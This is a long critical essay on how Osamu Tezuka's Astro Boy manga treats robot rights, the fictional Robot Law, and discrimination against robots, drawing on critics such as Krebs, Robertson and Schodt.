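# Robot rights, discrimination and civil status in Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy stories

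## What legal position do robots hold in the Astro Boy stories?

*Astro Boy* (*Tetsuwan Atomu*, roughly "Iron-Armed Atom") is a science-fiction manga, or Japanese comic, by Osamu Tezuka (1928–1989). Its hero is a 100,000-horsepower robot boy, called Atom in Japanese and Astro in English. He first appeared as a side character in Tezuka's serial *Ambassador Atom* (1951–1952), then got his own series, which ran in the boys' monthly *Shōnen* from April 1952 until the magazine closed in March 1968. The stories are set in the twenty-first century, among robots that think, feel and live alongside humans. Tezuka later recalled that the feelings were his editor's idea. He had doubted that a robot could carry a series, and the editor asked for one who would cry, laugh and lose his temper over injustice. Much of the series is about how the law should treat robots with feelings.

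The stories exist in more than one version. Tezuka redrew some pages as technology advanced, and young readers who knew about transistors found the vacuum tubes in Astro's brain old-fashioned. He also retold episodes, including Astro's origin, which he revisited in 1968. In *The Mystery Behind Astro Boy*, the manga critic Natsume (2022) judged that someone else had traced a panel in a 1975 Asahi Sonorama reprint. The English edition that Dark Horse published from 2002 to 2004 matches the Asahi Sonorama volumes, according to Natsume's translators. A reader who quotes a 1957 story in English may therefore be quoting a later version of it.

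### From substitute son to schoolboy

In the story, Astro's life begins on 7 April 2003. Dr. Tenma, director of the Ministry of Science, has lost his son Tobio in a traffic accident and uses all the ministry's knowledge and resources to build a robot in the boy's likeness. At first Tenma loves Astro as he loved Tobio, but he loses patience after noticing that Astro does not grow, and sells him to a circus.

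Tenma had felt affection for the robot, but the sale shows that the robot was legally his property, since a father cannot sell a son. The circus manager names the robot Astro and forces him to perform.

Professor Ochanomizu, who succeeds Tenma at the ministry, believes that robots have rights as humans do. His efforts lead the authorities to recognise what the story calls "robot right", which frees Astro. Ochanomizu becomes his guardian and builds him robot parents, with whom he lives in the suburbs while he attends an ordinary elementary school. (Tezuka remembered that readers found it funny for the parents to arrive after the child.) A robot sister, Uran, and a robot brother, Cobalt, also join the household.

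Astro's body and mind stay much the same throughout. He goes from substitute son to merchandise to free schoolboy because one man's feelings toward him change and another man changes the law. His freedom is real but rather dependent, since he gets it from a sympathetic official and holds it as a child under a guardian. He never grows up, so it is hard to see at what age the guardianship would end.

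"Robot right" exists in the stories, but its scope is less clear. It certainly ends the circus's hold on Astro, but in later stories robots still have to struggle for everything from public office to a day off work.

Tezuka also shows that Astro remains a machine an enemy can disable, even after the law stops treating him as goods. In the 1958 story "Crucifix Island", a villain's gun blows open the hatch in Astro's chest, and Astro freezes like a wooden doll and takes a kick. Natsume, who read the series as a boy, found it painful that Astro could turn in an instant from a living being into an automaton, and remembered no such fragility in the rival robot comic *Gigantor*.

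### The Robot Law

The right that frees Astro exists alongside a code that binds him. Tezuka's Robot Law has ten principles, which Frederik Schodt, the translator of the Dark Horse edition, set out in English in his book *Inside the Robot Kingdom* (1988). In paraphrase they run:

1. Robots exist to serve mankind.
2. A robot must not injure or kill a human.
3. A robot must call the human who made it "father".
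4. A robot may make anything except money.
5. A robot must not go abroad without permission.
6. Male and female robots must not exchange roles.
7. A robot must not alter its appearance or take on another identity without permission.
8. A robot made as an adult must not behave as a child.
9. A robot must not put back together a robot that humans have scrapped.
10. A robot must not damage human homes or tools.

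Four of these directly protect human interests. The second protects human bodies, the tenth protects human belongings, the fourth protects the currency, and the first states robots' purpose. Safety explains much less of the other six, since calling an engineer "father", for example, does not make a robot less dangerous. These six define a robot's status by fixing its country, sex, face and name, age and parentage and, in the ninth principle, by making its disposal final.

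Tezuka's robot laws invite comparison with the American writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm humans, require it to obey them, and then require it to protect itself. In *An Oscar for Wakamaru*, the anthropologist Robertson (2016) describes Asimov's laws as universal and abstract, with an emphasis on how exceptional humans are. Robertson reads Tezuka's laws as more concerned with humans and robots living together in a conventional family, and connects Astro's own robot family with the Japanese patriarchal household and its ranking of the sexes.

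The rule about fathers supports this, and it also shows that the family relationship is one-sided. It requires a robot to respect its maker as a parent but gives the maker no duty to care for the robot as a child. Taken literally, it would oblige Astro to keep calling Tenma "father" even after Tenma had sold him.

Commentators differ a little over the rule on sex, though on either reading someone other than the robot decides its gender. *On the Anticipation of Ethical Conflicts between Humans and Robots* (Krebs, 2006) describes the rule as a flat ban on robots changing their assigned gender. Robertson quotes it as a ban on exchanging roles, and thinks the seventh principle would seem to let a robot change gender with permission. But the rule on sex does not mention permission, while the rules on travel and appearance do, so Robertson's exception works only if a change of gender counts as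 a change of appearance or identity.

None of the ten principles gives a robot a right in the usual sense of a claim that some human has a duty to respect. No principle forbids a human to strike a robot, sell it, overwork it or scrap it. Tezuka's code lacks even the duty of self-preservation found in Asimov's laws. The fourth principle comes closest to granting a right, since it leaves robots free to make what they like, but that freedom is of limited use to a worker who exists to serve, and it includes no claim to own the product. The rules on travel and identity offer even less. If a robot can receive permission, then presumably it can ask for it and some office must consider the request, but the principles name neither the office nor the grounds on which it may refuse.

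So any protection robots have must come from the "robot right" that Ochanomizu secured, not from the code. That right, under which nobody may hold a robot in bondage, fits awkwardly with a code that opens by declaring that robots exist for the sake of someone else.

Still, the code treats robots as more than ordinary machines. A rule against leaving the country, for example, assumes that robots can understand it, follow it and sometimes decide to disobey it. In Asimov's stories the laws are built into robots' brains, whereas Tezuka's read more like statutes that robots can break. Astro does break them, and another robot, the Blue Knight, later revolts openly.

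### An illegal journey

In "The Ghost Manufacturing Machine", published in January 1957 as a booklet with *Shōnen*, Astro breaks the fifth principle, which forbids him to leave the country without permission. He leaves in secret to save his guardian, Ochanomizu, whom a criminal has in his power abroad.

Krebs considers the episode typical. Tezuka, like Asimov, makes a robot choose between obeying the law and doing what is plainly right, which shows the reader that no short list of rules could cover every case. Krebs also concludes that a robot in these stories can become autonomous only by overcoming rigid rules and central control.

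This example only weakly supports that second step. Astro breaks a lesser rule of the code to follow its first principle, because he goes abroad to help a human, the man to whom he owes his freedom. A robot who fully believed that robots exist to serve mankind could make the same journey. A harder case would be a robot who crossed the border for its own reasons, such as wanting to see another country or being tired of its employer. Readers can easily excuse Astro because he is rescuing someone, but they might not excuse that robot.

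Krebs says the same story raises the question of whether scientists should withhold robot technology from public authorities that fall short of democracy and civil rights. The robots in such plots, other than Astro, may recognise that humans are misusing them, but the Robot Law prevents them from defending themselves, and they end up as the victims. In these plots the law fails even at its apparent purpose, because the duty not to harm humans covers criminals as well as bystanders, so whoever controls a robot can count on it not to harm them.

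### At school, at work and under suspicion

In daily life, the rule against harming humans affects Astro most often at school. A ban on hitting children is reasonable, since he is strong enough to kill a classmate by accident, but it also means that children can taunt him for being a robot without risk of being hit. Astro manages to stay on good terms with one boy in his class who is rough and sometimes mean. His patience speaks well of his temper, but he has no other lawful option, so it is difficult to tell how much of his good behaviour is by choice.

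Other robots suffer worse than taunts, and in "Robot Land" they do forced labour beneath a theme park. Tezuka had already linked entertainment with bondage in the circus that bought Astro. "Robot right" freed Astro, who now lives as a schoolboy, but other robots are still held in bondage. Such a right needs someone to enforce it, and in these stories that tends to be Astro himself.

Robots get little help from the police. Inspector Tawashi is a dedicated detective in most respects, but he is hostile to robots and suspects one whenever a crime occurs. He has suspected Astro several times. His subordinate, Inspector Nakamura, sympathises with robots, so the prejudice is not the policy of the whole force, though it is the attitude of the senior officer. Even an innocent, well-known robot who helps the police can be a suspect at the start of each case because he is a robot.

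Readers of the Dark Horse volumes first meet Tawashi in "The Third Magician", where a criminal exploits this habit of mind. Dark Horse's *Astro Boy Volume 2 TPB* (2002), the publisher's page for the English edition, describes a plot in which someone duplicates a robot magician to start a movement against intelligent robots, and Astro has to expose the conspiracy. A fan-written guide, *Astroboy Volume 2*, says the serial ran from October 1961 to January 1962 and gives more detail. The robot is Kino, a famous stage magician. A human rival, Noh Uno, captures him and builds a double programmed to commit crimes on command. The police receive a message in Kino's name boasting that they cannot stop him from stealing a collection of paintings from a museum. The paintings vanish, and Kino appears guilty. He escapes and persuades Astro of the truth, and together they catch Noh Uno and the double and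 recover the paintings.

Krebs argues that the real conflicts in Tezuka's stories are between the people who develop robots and the people who use them, and that the robots themselves are neutral tools or partners. This plot partly fits that account, since Noh Uno is a human criminal and the double is his instrument. But a theft by one robot could start a movement against all intelligent robots only if people were already prepared to hold all of them responsible. Nobody would expect Noh Uno's own conviction to set off a campaign against human magicians. His scheme relies on this difference in treatment, and therefore on an existing conflict between humans and robots.

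Kino clears his name and Noh Uno goes to jail. But Kino is breaking down because of what Noh Uno did to him, and before he collapses he has Ochanomizu reprogram the double to take his place. He consoles Astro by saying that he will live on in the double, the third magician of the title.

Astro grieves for Kino, but the plot summary does not mention anyone grieving for the double or asking him whether he wants to become somebody else. The double committed his crimes under a program he did not choose, and he loses whatever self he had under another. Under the seventh principle, a robot may not take on a new identity without permission, and in this case a robot and the robots' best human friend arrange the change themselves. The law will restore Kino's reputation, while the double, built to the same design, serves as a replacement body.

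## Can robots win equality by lawful means?

Kino wanted only to clear his name, but in three other stories robots try to improve their position through the law. Each time, some humans refuse to accept the result. A robot in parliament wins a holiday for robots in "Mad Machine" (1958), and a robot is elected president in "His Highness Deadcross" (1960). Both gains survive, but the first robot to gain legal rights comes to a terrible end in "The Tragedy of Bailey" (1968).

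### A day off

"Mad Machine" is only eighteen pages long, according to Woodrow Phoenix, who reviewed the English edition. Comics Review's *Astro Boy volume 3* (2016) dates it to August and September 1958, while Astro Boy Wiki's *Mad Machine*, a fan-written summary, gives only September.

Mr. Colt, the first robot to sit in parliament, has gotten a law passed that gives every robot in Japan one day of rest a year, called Machine Day. The bosses of a firm named Colossal resent the law and agree to pay a mad scientist, Dr. Foola (Dr. Nutso in Comics Review's account), one billion yen for a device whose waves make robots and all other machines malfunction.

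Foola betrays his clients five minutes before noon, when he warns Ochanomizu of the attack and demands a second billion to call it off. The warning gives Ochanomizu time to take Astro apart so that the waves cannot affect him. At noon, robots, cars and radios go wild. Foola's appalled clients beg him to stop, and he asks them for two billion more. Ochanomizu notices that the device occasionally pauses for about three minutes. During one pause, he puts Astro back together, and Astro destroys the device inside the booby-trapped Colossal skyscraper. Foola goes to jail, and Colt renames the holiday "Astroboy Day".

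Krebs summarises the plot as a robot official's demand for a work-free day, which humans at first resist. In the wiki's fuller account, the holiday is already law when the trouble starts, and Comics Review agrees that Colt's real difficulties follow his success. The lawful method has therefore worked, since a robot held a seat, proposed a law and got it passed. But its opponents turn to sabotage, and it remains in doubt whether they will accept the law.

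A billion yen seems a lot to pay over one day's labour a year. According to the wiki, the clients want Foola to put robots in their proper place, so the insult of a robot holiday may bother them at least as much as the lost labour. They may also fear that robots who win one holiday will ask for another.

The robots gain little from Machine Day. They still work the other 364 days, and neither summary mentions wages or a right to leave an employer. But the holiday is a new concession, since the Robot Law has no obvious place for a day on which robots serve nobody. Colt means the new name to thank Astro, but a holiday that belonged to all robots now honours one of them for saving the country, as though rest were a reward for exceptional service.

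### A robot president

In "His Highness Deadcross", which ran in *Shōnen* from September to December 1960, Gravia has become the first country to elect a robot as president. The winner, Rag, promised to make life easier for his fellow robots, whom humans had traditionally regarded as slaves. A secret society led by a masked man, His Highness Deadcross, is threatening Rag and his supporters, and a robot envoy asks Astro for help.

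The fan guide *Astroboy Volume 2* recounts the plot. Astro travels to Gravia in disguise, destroys giant crab-like robots that attack President Rag's home, and promises to protect him. Astro's teacher, Mr. Mustachio, has followed him there. Deadcross captures Mustachio and tortures him to make him send Astro back to Japan. He then seizes Rag, removes his electronic brain and uses his body as a puppet to renounce the presidency in public. He also destroys Astro, but only after Astro has freed Mustachio. Mustachio and Rag's right-hand man recover Astro's body, and Ochanomizu arrives to help repair it. Astro then defeats the society, helps arrest Deadcross and makes him give back Rag's brain, and Rag returns to office.

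Deadcross turns out to be Rag's maker. He had wanted a robot to help him become president, but Rag ran against him. The Robot Law would require Rag to call Deadcross "father", but none of its ten principles forbids a robot from running against his father in an election.

Deadcross stages a resignation rather than destroying Rag, presumably because Gravians would more readily accept a president who stepped down than one who vanished. The trick works only because Rag is a robot. A conspirator can threaten or blackmail a human president, but he cannot remove the president's mind and keep a working body to read the speech. Winning the election gives Rag authority over the country but does not protect him from a man who knows how to open him up.

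The guide does not mention whether Gravia's robots can vote. If they can, they already had a major political right while living much as slaves. If they cannot, human voters chose a robot who promised to help robots over the human who had built him, which would be a more hopeful result than anything Astro achieves by fighting. Either way, a robot becomes president, but Rag campaigned on easier lives for robots, not freedom, and the plot ends before he keeps that promise.

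Astro restores the elected president by force. In *Astro Boy 1&2*, a review for Anime News Network, Brienza found the story high-minded but could not take its pacifist message very seriously, since a few chapters later Astro is eager to take his robot enemies apart for good. Some of the fighting was there to satisfy readers. Comics Review notes that Tezuka often complained that he had to interrupt his plots because readers of boys' comics expected a big fight in every episode. The battle with the crabs is therefore poor evidence that Tezuka thought robots needed force to obtain their rights. But even with fewer fights, the plot would still have voters settle the question, a conspirator overturn their decision, and the president's side secretly send abroad for a robot strong enough to restore him.

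### How far do the two victories go?

Krebs uses these two stories to argue that Tezuka firmly supports equal rights. Krebs reads both as stories about which civil and political rights robots should have, and "His Highness Deadcross" as an account of their long, hard road to political emancipation. Krebs concludes that the robots in both stories eventually gain their rights and recognition as humans' equals. Krebs considers Tezuka's picture of the twenty-first-century "robot society" optimistic, even euphoric about technology.

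Krebs is surely right about Tezuka's sympathies. Colt and Rag ask for modest, decent things, and their opponents are corrupt businessmen, an extortionist and a torturer. Nobody in either story makes a respectable case against them.

The claim about equality goes too far, though. A worker who gets one free day a year from a grudging employer is not that employer's equal, and robots still need the relief that the president promises them. Comics Review's standing introduction to the series describes robots' human rights as limited, which fits both endings better. Colt and Rag are also each the first of their kind, so their success proves that a robot can reach high office but is weak evidence of how ordinary robots in factories or mines are treated.

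Rag also does not fit Krebs's division between developers and users, because the quarrel in Gravia is between a developer and a robot with his own political programme.

### Bailey

Krebs mentions the newspaper serial in which Bailey appears, but only as a sequel for adults about the technical side of Astro, and does not discuss Bailey. The serial, known in English as *"Once Upon a Time" Astro Boy Tales*, ran in the daily *Sankei Shimbun* from 24 January 1967 to 8 February 1969. Astro Boy Wiki gives 4 January 1967 to 28 February 1969, with each day off by one digit. Krebs gives September 1968 to February 1969, which fits only the last of the three parts. Comics Review's *Osamu Tezuka's Original Astro Boy volume 6 & 7* (2021) dates the first part from 24 January to 23 December 1967 and the second from 24 December 1967 to 27 September 1968. Bailey's chapter began in June 1968, according to Astro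 Boy Wiki's *The Tragedy of Bailey*, so it belongs to the second part. On Krebs's dates, the serial would have started after Bailey's story appeared.

An explosion throws Astro back fifty years to 1969, where he runs out of power. When an old friend, now a rich businessman, revives him in 1993, robots are common, but humans deliberately limit what they can do, use them as an underclass of workers and send them to the scrap heap. An unsupervised robot in a human zone faces instant destruction. Dark Horse's publisher page, *Astro Boy Volume 7 TPB*, compares these robots to slaves and broken toys.

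Criminals frame Chiruchiru, an advanced robot and Ochanomizu's latest success, for a robbery, and it goes on trial for its life. Astro and a businessman's daughter try to save it, but the thieves outwit Astro, and Comics Review describes the justice that follows as cruelly biased. The trial is a kind of recognition, since nobody prosecutes an ordinary machine, but it does Chiruchiru little good.

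"The Tragedy of Bailey" is set later, in the twenty-first century, and forms part of a retelling of Astro's origin. Astro still goes by the dead boy's name, and the Tenma family is breaking up. A businessman's behind-the-scenes dealings enabled Tenma to finish Astro, and Tenma now hands him over to the businessman. Astro is drawn into a plot to force America to recognise robot rights. The plot fails and ends horrifically for Bailey, whom Comics Review calls a pioneering freedom fighter. The Slings and Arrows' review, *Astro Boy Volume 7*, identifies Bailey as the first robot to gain legal rights and adds that Astro learns in this chapter about robots' awful living conditions.

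TV Tropes' *Astro Boy* page, which fans write and edit, describes the backer as a suspicious-looking Japanese-American who offers to fund Tenma's project if he can borrow the finished robot for one day. He is a civil-rights activist, and he uses the day only to show Astro how badly robots need rights. Comics Review also describes the businessman, his help to Tenma, the handover and the cause, but only TV Tropes mentions his ethnicity and the one-day loan. In Comics Review, he goes further than showing Astro how other robots live and involves him in a plot to force a government to act. If that version is right, the campaign did not rely only on petitions and courts.

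The campaigner wants America to stop treating robots as things, yet his bargain with Astro's maker treats Astro as property to be borrowed, and neither account mentions anyone asking Astro whether he agrees.

Neither review specifies whether Bailey becomes a citizen, a legal resident or a robot whom nobody owns. His rights are presumably American ones, given the aim of the plot. Neither review names the people responsible for his end, although The Slings and Arrows mentions angry anti-robot humans in the same volume. In one review Bailey has gained legal rights, while in the other the attempt to win recognition is doomed. Both accounts could be true if the law recognised Bailey himself and the wider campaign then failed, but this is an inference.

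In every version, legal recognition fails to keep Bailey safe, which is hard to reconcile with Krebs's optimistic view of robot society. Colt's holiday and Rag's presidency were also attacked, but they survived because Astro was there at full strength, with Ochanomizu there to reassemble him. In 1968 Astro is newly built, bewildered and on loan, and Bailey gets no such help.

The order of events offers a possible defence of Krebs's reading. Bailey's story takes place around the time of Astro's creation, before Ochanomizu wins "robot right", whereas Colt's and Rag's stories take place when Astro is living with his robot family. On that timeline Bailey is an early martyr, and robots later reach parliament and a presidency. But Tezuka published the stories in the opposite order. He drew the two victories for a boys' magazine, and Bailey's defeat about eight years after the second of them, in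 a newspaper serial that also has Astro fighting American jets as they bomb Vietnamese peasants. Neither order settles the matter, because Tezuka cared less about continuity than his fans did. The defence also supports only part of Krebs's reading, because the progress it allows for involves sacrifices that Krebs's summary does not mention.

Krebs's point about technology holds up better. Judging from the reviews, the failure is human, since Bailey does not malfunction and his makers did not build him badly.

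Astro returns to Japan from America knowing how robots live, but his own position is no better, and Tenma can still do what he likes with him. Tenma sells him to the circus in a drunken rage, despite Mrs. Tenma's efforts to prevent it, and the second part ends with Astro a battered slave. In the next volume, according to Penguin Random House's *Astro Boy Volume 8*, he still has to begin the fight for robots' rights.

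## Must robots be obedient or human-like to deserve equality?

Colt, Rag and Bailey all want humans to improve robots' legal status. The title character of "The Blue Knight", which ran in *Shōnen* from October 1965 to March 1966, instead wants to destroy the Robot Law and found a country where no robot has to obey humans, and he is willing to kill for it. His grievances are as legitimate as any robot's in the series, but he is neither obedient nor kind.

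### The Knight's family

The fan site Astroboy Online gives the fullest account of the plot. The Knight rides a flying robot horse and carries a lance. He attacks mines where robots work and plants that scrap old robots, and feels no remorse when humans die. He thinks robots who oppose him are fools for siding with slaveholders, so he destroys them too, including a White Knight that French scientists built to stop him. One night he asks Astro to help him create a robot kingdom. Astro says he cannot allow innocent humans to be killed, and they fight.

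The reader learns only near the end what made the Knight like this. Dr. Los (Ross in some accounts) had built a young man named Blue Bon, then a sister, Maria, and a small brother, Tonto, and loved them as his children. Count Burg was struck by Maria's beauty and asked to marry her. No human had ever married a robot, but Maria was happy, and Los and Blue Bon consented. On his estate Burg whipped his robot servants, whom he considered vermin, and told Maria that she was different. She kept objecting, so he began to abuse her too. When he caught her telephoning Los, he beat her with an electric whip. Tonto took a flying car to rescue her, but Burg smashed him and Maria to pieces and dumped them on Los's doorstep. Blue Bon, mad with grief, destroyed Burg's castle.

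Not everyone describes the family this way. The critic Philip Brophy's notes for a slide lecture, Brophy (2003), in *Robots, Cyborgs & Androids in the Manga of Osamu Tezuka*, call Maria and Tonto the Knight's wife and son. The sibling version is much more likely. Brophy's notes are only captions, while in the longer account Blue Bon consents to Maria's wedding, which would be a strange thing for her husband to do. Astro Boy Wiki also makes her his younger sister and says that Los raised her as a daughter. (The wiki's page on the Knight shares much of its wording with Astroboy Online, so the two are hardly independent.)

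As a count's wife, Maria has a higher civil status than almost any other robot in the series, but this does not help her. Burg's affection depends on her being an exception, so she loses it once she sides with the other robots. The plot summary mentions no charge against him for the two killings, and by the time of the main story he is advising scientists and the police.

Los wrongs Blue Bon too, although he means well. He could not bear to throw away the bodies of Tonto and Maria, so without telling Blue Bon, he gave him the power to turn into either of them. According to Brophy, he used their heads to do this. Blue Bon felt like a freak when he found out, and began to hate Los, who then built him the armour that hides him. As Tonto, Blue Bon attends Astro's school, where a boy called Shibugaki hits him and dares him to hit back, knowing the law forbids it. Blue Bon hits back anyway, and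 does not care when Astro tells him he could have killed the boy.

### The sword test

Burg's plan for dealing with the Knight begins with an accident.

1. The Knight is duelling with Astro on the sea floor when a submarine approaches. He leaves in a hurry and forgets his sword. Astro touches it and gets a shock.
2. Burg, who was aboard the submarine, takes the sword to the Ministry of Science and tests it on robots. Some get a shock and others can hold it comfortably.
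3. He concludes that only robots of the Knight's kind can hold the sword, and that they must therefore be as dangerous as he is.
4. Inspector Tawashi agrees that the police need copies, so that they can try the sword on every robot. A robot who gets a shock is innocent, and a robot who does not goes to the scrapyard.

Ochanomizu objects, but the others overrule him, and Burg secretly ties him up in the ministry's basement. The police drag away robots, who protest that they have done nothing wrong. The Slings and Arrows' *Astro Boy Volume 19* puts their number in the thousands and calls the places that hold them concentration camps.

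Burg's reasoning has two flaws. The Knight can hold the sword, but that does not mean everyone who can hold it is like him. And even if only robots built like the Knight could hold it, the way he was built did not make him violent. He lived peacefully with Los until Burg killed his brother and sister, so Burg is in a better position than anyone at the ministry to know that his construction was not the cause.

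The officials have some reason to look for the source of danger inside robots. Ochanomizu recalls Atlas, the first robot on record to hurt humans deliberately, who had a device called the Omega Factor built into him. But the sword does not detect the Omega Factor, and nobody checks whether the robots who can hold the sword have ever hurt anyone. Rebels are also rare, so a loose test can condemn many innocent robots for each rebel it finds. Suppose a city has 10,000 robots, including ten secret rebels, and that all ten rebels and a third of the peaceful robots can hold the sword. The police would then scrap about 3,300 innocent robots along with the ten rebels.

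When the police test Astro's household with the sword, they declare Astro, Uran and Cobalt safe but not their parents. They therefore leave one of the most powerful robots in the world free and condemn a suburban couple to be scrapped. This drives Astro to rebel. He takes his parents back by force, and the whole family flees to the mountains, where the Knight is gathering hundreds of fugitives.

Astro had turned the Knight down when the argument was about miners and scrapped robots he didn't know, but he changes his mind when the police come for his parents. More than family loyalty seems to be involved, because he keeps to his earlier objection to killing innocent people. In the mountains, he supports a robot nation but does not want to hurt humans needlessly. He could have relied on his own good test result and stayed at home, but that would have meant accepting the test as a fair way to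 decide who lives.

### Feeling, restraint and sacrifice

Burg attacks the camp with tanks and missiles and paralyses the robots with a magnetic pulse. Uran and Cobalt tunnel under the lines, seize Burg and make him order his men to switch off the pulse. When the robot fighters run low on energy, the civilians give them their own energy. The robots win, and the Knight announces that he will execute the captured soldiers.

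Astro protests, and the two fight again. Los arrives with Ochanomizu, whom he has freed, and is about to explain the Knight's past when the Knight throws a spear at him. Astro gets in the way and is destroyed. Ochanomizu tells the Knight that he may hate humans, but some robots will die for them. The Knight is humbled. He lets Los explain his past, takes off his armour and apologises for what he did to Astro. Burg then breaks away from his guards, picks up the spear and drives it through the Knight's unprotected back. Ochanomizu beats Burg up and hammers him into the ground with his nose.

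Ochanomizu's rebuke tells a robot why he should not hate all humans. His words make it sound as though robots prove their worth by dying for humans, which would be a terrible standard, and no human dies for a robot in the plot summary. But he is not telling humans that robots have now earned protection, and he opposed the sword test before Astro had sacrificed anything.

Restraint is not a convincing basis for robots' worth either. Astro is right about the prisoners, who can no longer hurt anyone. But if a robot had to show restraint to count, humans should have to as well, and Burg showed none when he killed Maria, yet nobody proposes to scrap him. Relenting also doesn't protect the Knight, since one of the prisoners he has just spared kills him. The 1963 television version is softer. According to Astro Boy Wiki, Astro loses only an arm, and Burg dies when the cliff under him crumbles.

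The capacity to feel best explains why robots in the story deserve equality. Maria does nothing for mankind except object to cruelty, and readers can see that Burg wronged her without knowing whether she was useful or obedient. Natsume describes Astro as extremely emotional, with unpredictable moods and a sense of justice that can become tiresome. According to Yatta-Tachi's fan-written guide, *Introduction to Tetsuwan Atom (Astro Boy)*, some humans in the series refuse robots empathy because they think robots' feelings are not "real". Burg probably does not share this view, since punishment with an electric whip would make little sense if robots felt nothing.

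The Knight's strong feelings do not make him good. His grief leads him to kill people who never harmed his family, and he is as ready as any human to destroy a robot who takes the wrong side. Restraint therefore matters to how robots may fight for their rights, but their having rights does not depend on it.

### An Astro who does not care about humans

The sequels show what happens when Astro himself stops being kind. The Slings and Arrows reports that Tezuka, in his introduction to these stories, said he was pressed in 1965 to make Astro darker and angrier to suit the mood of the times. He did so reluctantly and found that readers disliked the result as much as he did.

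In "Astro Boy Reborn" (March to May 1966), Ochanomizu fails twenty-three times to repair Astro and turns to Tenma, who wants to own Astro again and have Astro's robot family scrapped. Astro's parents tearfully volunteer. Ochanomizu is the robots' best human friend, but he unhappily goes along with scrapping two of them to bring back the one he loves most. He lets Tenma take Astro away, and the ministry locks the family in a warehouse.

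After Tenma revives him, Astro refuses to call him father. He declares the laboratory a place for robots only, drags both scientists outside and sets off to free his family. In "The Melanin Tribe" (June to August 1966), as described in Astroboy Online's *Astroboy Volume 20*, he releases every robot in the warehouse, including defective ones who then cause trouble in the streets. His family's house was sold while they were in storage, but the new owners are robots, so he leaves them in peace and carries off Mr. Mustachio's house instead. He then leaves for Africa with Uran to found a robot nation. The morning after they arrive, they find a dying doctor who begs for water. Astro tries to drive off in the man's ambulance, but Uran forces him to turn back.

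Astro treats the doctor appallingly, but his complaints about the warehouse and the house are sound. Tezuka could have explored what humans owe a wronged robot who is no longer likeable, but instead he introduces Bulbo, a robot prince who keeps human slaves and plans to wipe out humanity with a disease. Astro defeats him, spares him because his human adoptive mother pleads for him, and becomes his old self again. The Slings and Arrows' *Astro Boy Volume 20* calls this an anticlimax that resets all the contradictions. The criticism seems fair, because Bulbo reduces the choice to humans ruling robots or robots ruling humans, and the story never explores a country where neither rules the other.

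The next story, "Meeva" (September to December 1966), has a quieter scene that makes a stronger case for equality. Tenma comes to the family's door to claim Astro, and the robot parents refuse because the robot registry lists Astro as their child. Tenma threatens them with a gun, then admits that he is in the wrong. The two robots have a legal claim against a human, and he accepts it without anyone having to die.

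The 2003 television series gives the Knight a different past and a happier ending. According to Astro Boy Wiki, he starts as a repair robot at a fighting arena in space, and his owner throws him into space for trying to free the other robots. Later, humans decide to dismantle every robot of one model because of a false report that one of them pushed a girl down the stairs, which repeats the mistake of the sword test. The Knight founds a robot state in Antarctica, and after a war he leads his followers away to look for another planet. Unlike in the manga, they survive and are free. But they gain their freedom by leaving Earth, so humans there never have to live beside a robot nation.

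### A man who becomes a robot

If robots had to be human-like to deserve equality, someone would have to draw a line between humans and robots. Tezuka's "The Artificial Sun" (December 1959 to February 1960) makes that difficult. Its detective, whom Krebs calls Homespun and the English edition calls Sherlock Holmspun, hates robots and resents having to work with Astro. Comics Review's *Astro Boy volume 5* (2019) mentions his "dreadful secret shame". Astroboy Online's *Astroboy Volume 5* explains that a car bomb wounded him so badly that surgeons replaced his limbs and torso with metal, and only his head is still flesh. Astro's kindness gradually softens him. At the end, a criminal shoots him in the head, surgeons give him an artificial one, and he announces that he is proud to be a robot.

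Krebs takes this to mean that humans and robots are fundamentally similar, and that changing from one to the other doesn't make someone a different kind of being. This is convincing when only the limbs and torso are replaced, since nobody thinks a man loses his rights when he loses his legs. Replacing the head is a harder case, because the bullet kills him and a sceptic could say that the proud robot in the last scene is a copy. Tezuka treats the robot as the same man, who remembers what Astro taught him. If that is right, it would be absurd for him to lose his civil status because of the operation, or to need permission to go home to Britain.

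His reason for being proud is less helpful. He says that many humans are selfish, whereas robots always uphold justice and help others. He has gone from thinking badly of all robots to thinking well of all of them, so the Blue Knight would disappoint him.

According to the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*'s *Astro Boy* entry (2021), a villain in the 1963 television series remarks that Astro cannot be considered human because he is incapable of evil. The remark would hurt, since the entry also says that the television Astro wants more than anything to be a real boy. But it is a weak argument against equality, because Astro can suffer even if he is not human, and it would be perverse to give him fewer rights for being better behaved. It is also doubtful that Astro is incapable of evil in the manga, where the rebuilt Astro is quite ready to leave a man to die.

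The villain has a point about praise, because if Astro were incapable of doing wrong, he would deserve no credit for objecting to the execution of prisoners.

### Equal, and made to serve

The critic Bill Benzon has observed that the heroes of these stories say both that robots are humans' equals and that they were made to serve humans. The Robot Law opens with the claim that robots were made to serve, and Ochanomizu, who defends their equality, works for the ministry that builds them.

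The two claims are compatible if the second is only about why humans build robots. Parents may have a child because they want help on the farm, but the child does not owe them a lifetime of farm work. Tenma built Astro to replace Tobio, but only Tenma thinks Astro has to go on being Tobio. Equals can also serve one another, as nurses and firefighters do, if they agree to the work and can leave it.

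Robots cannot be the equals of humans if being made to serve creates a duty to serve. A robot who may not refuse an order is not the equal of the person giving it, however kind that person is. The Blue Knight is right about this, and he demands a place where robots need not do what humans tell them, which is a freedom any human adult would ordinarily have.

The sequel makes it hard to dismiss the burden of this duty on the grounds that robots such as Astro are glad to help. Tenma changes what Astro wants by rebuilding him, and Astro, who loved humans, wakes up indifferent to them. If an engineer can do that, he could also build a robot who is always happy to serve, and the robot's happiness would tell us very little about whether he was free to refuse.

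## Whose discrimination do the stories describe?

Tezuka gave his own answer in 1967, fifteen years into the series. He wrote in the newspaper *Tokyo Shimbun* that his subject was the deep misunderstandings that might arise between humans and robots, and that he had never meant to celebrate a glorious scientific civilisation. He traced this subject to the end of the war, when a group of American soldiers beat him because he could not make himself understood in English. Schodt reports the article in *The Astro Boy Essays* (2007), and Bill Benzon quotes the passage in *The Robot as Subaltern* (2010).

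*War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu* (Tanaka, 2010) gives a different account, in which a single soldier hit Tezuka as he tried to stop the soldier from tearing up a picture Tezuka had drawn to sell to the troops. Tezuka may have been attacked twice, or one account may be wrong. In Schodt's version, the violence comes from a failure to communicate, but Tanaka's soldier presumably knew what he was doing, since it would have been clear without any English that Tezuka wanted his drawing back.

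Many of the stories are closer to Tanaka's version. Robots and humans in the series speak the same language, and Count Burg understands that Maria objects to his whip.

The beating also explains only part of the series, since the idea of giving Astro feelings came from Tezuka's editor. In the passage Schodt reports, Tezuka says where his theme came from but doesn't say that the robots represent the Japanese.

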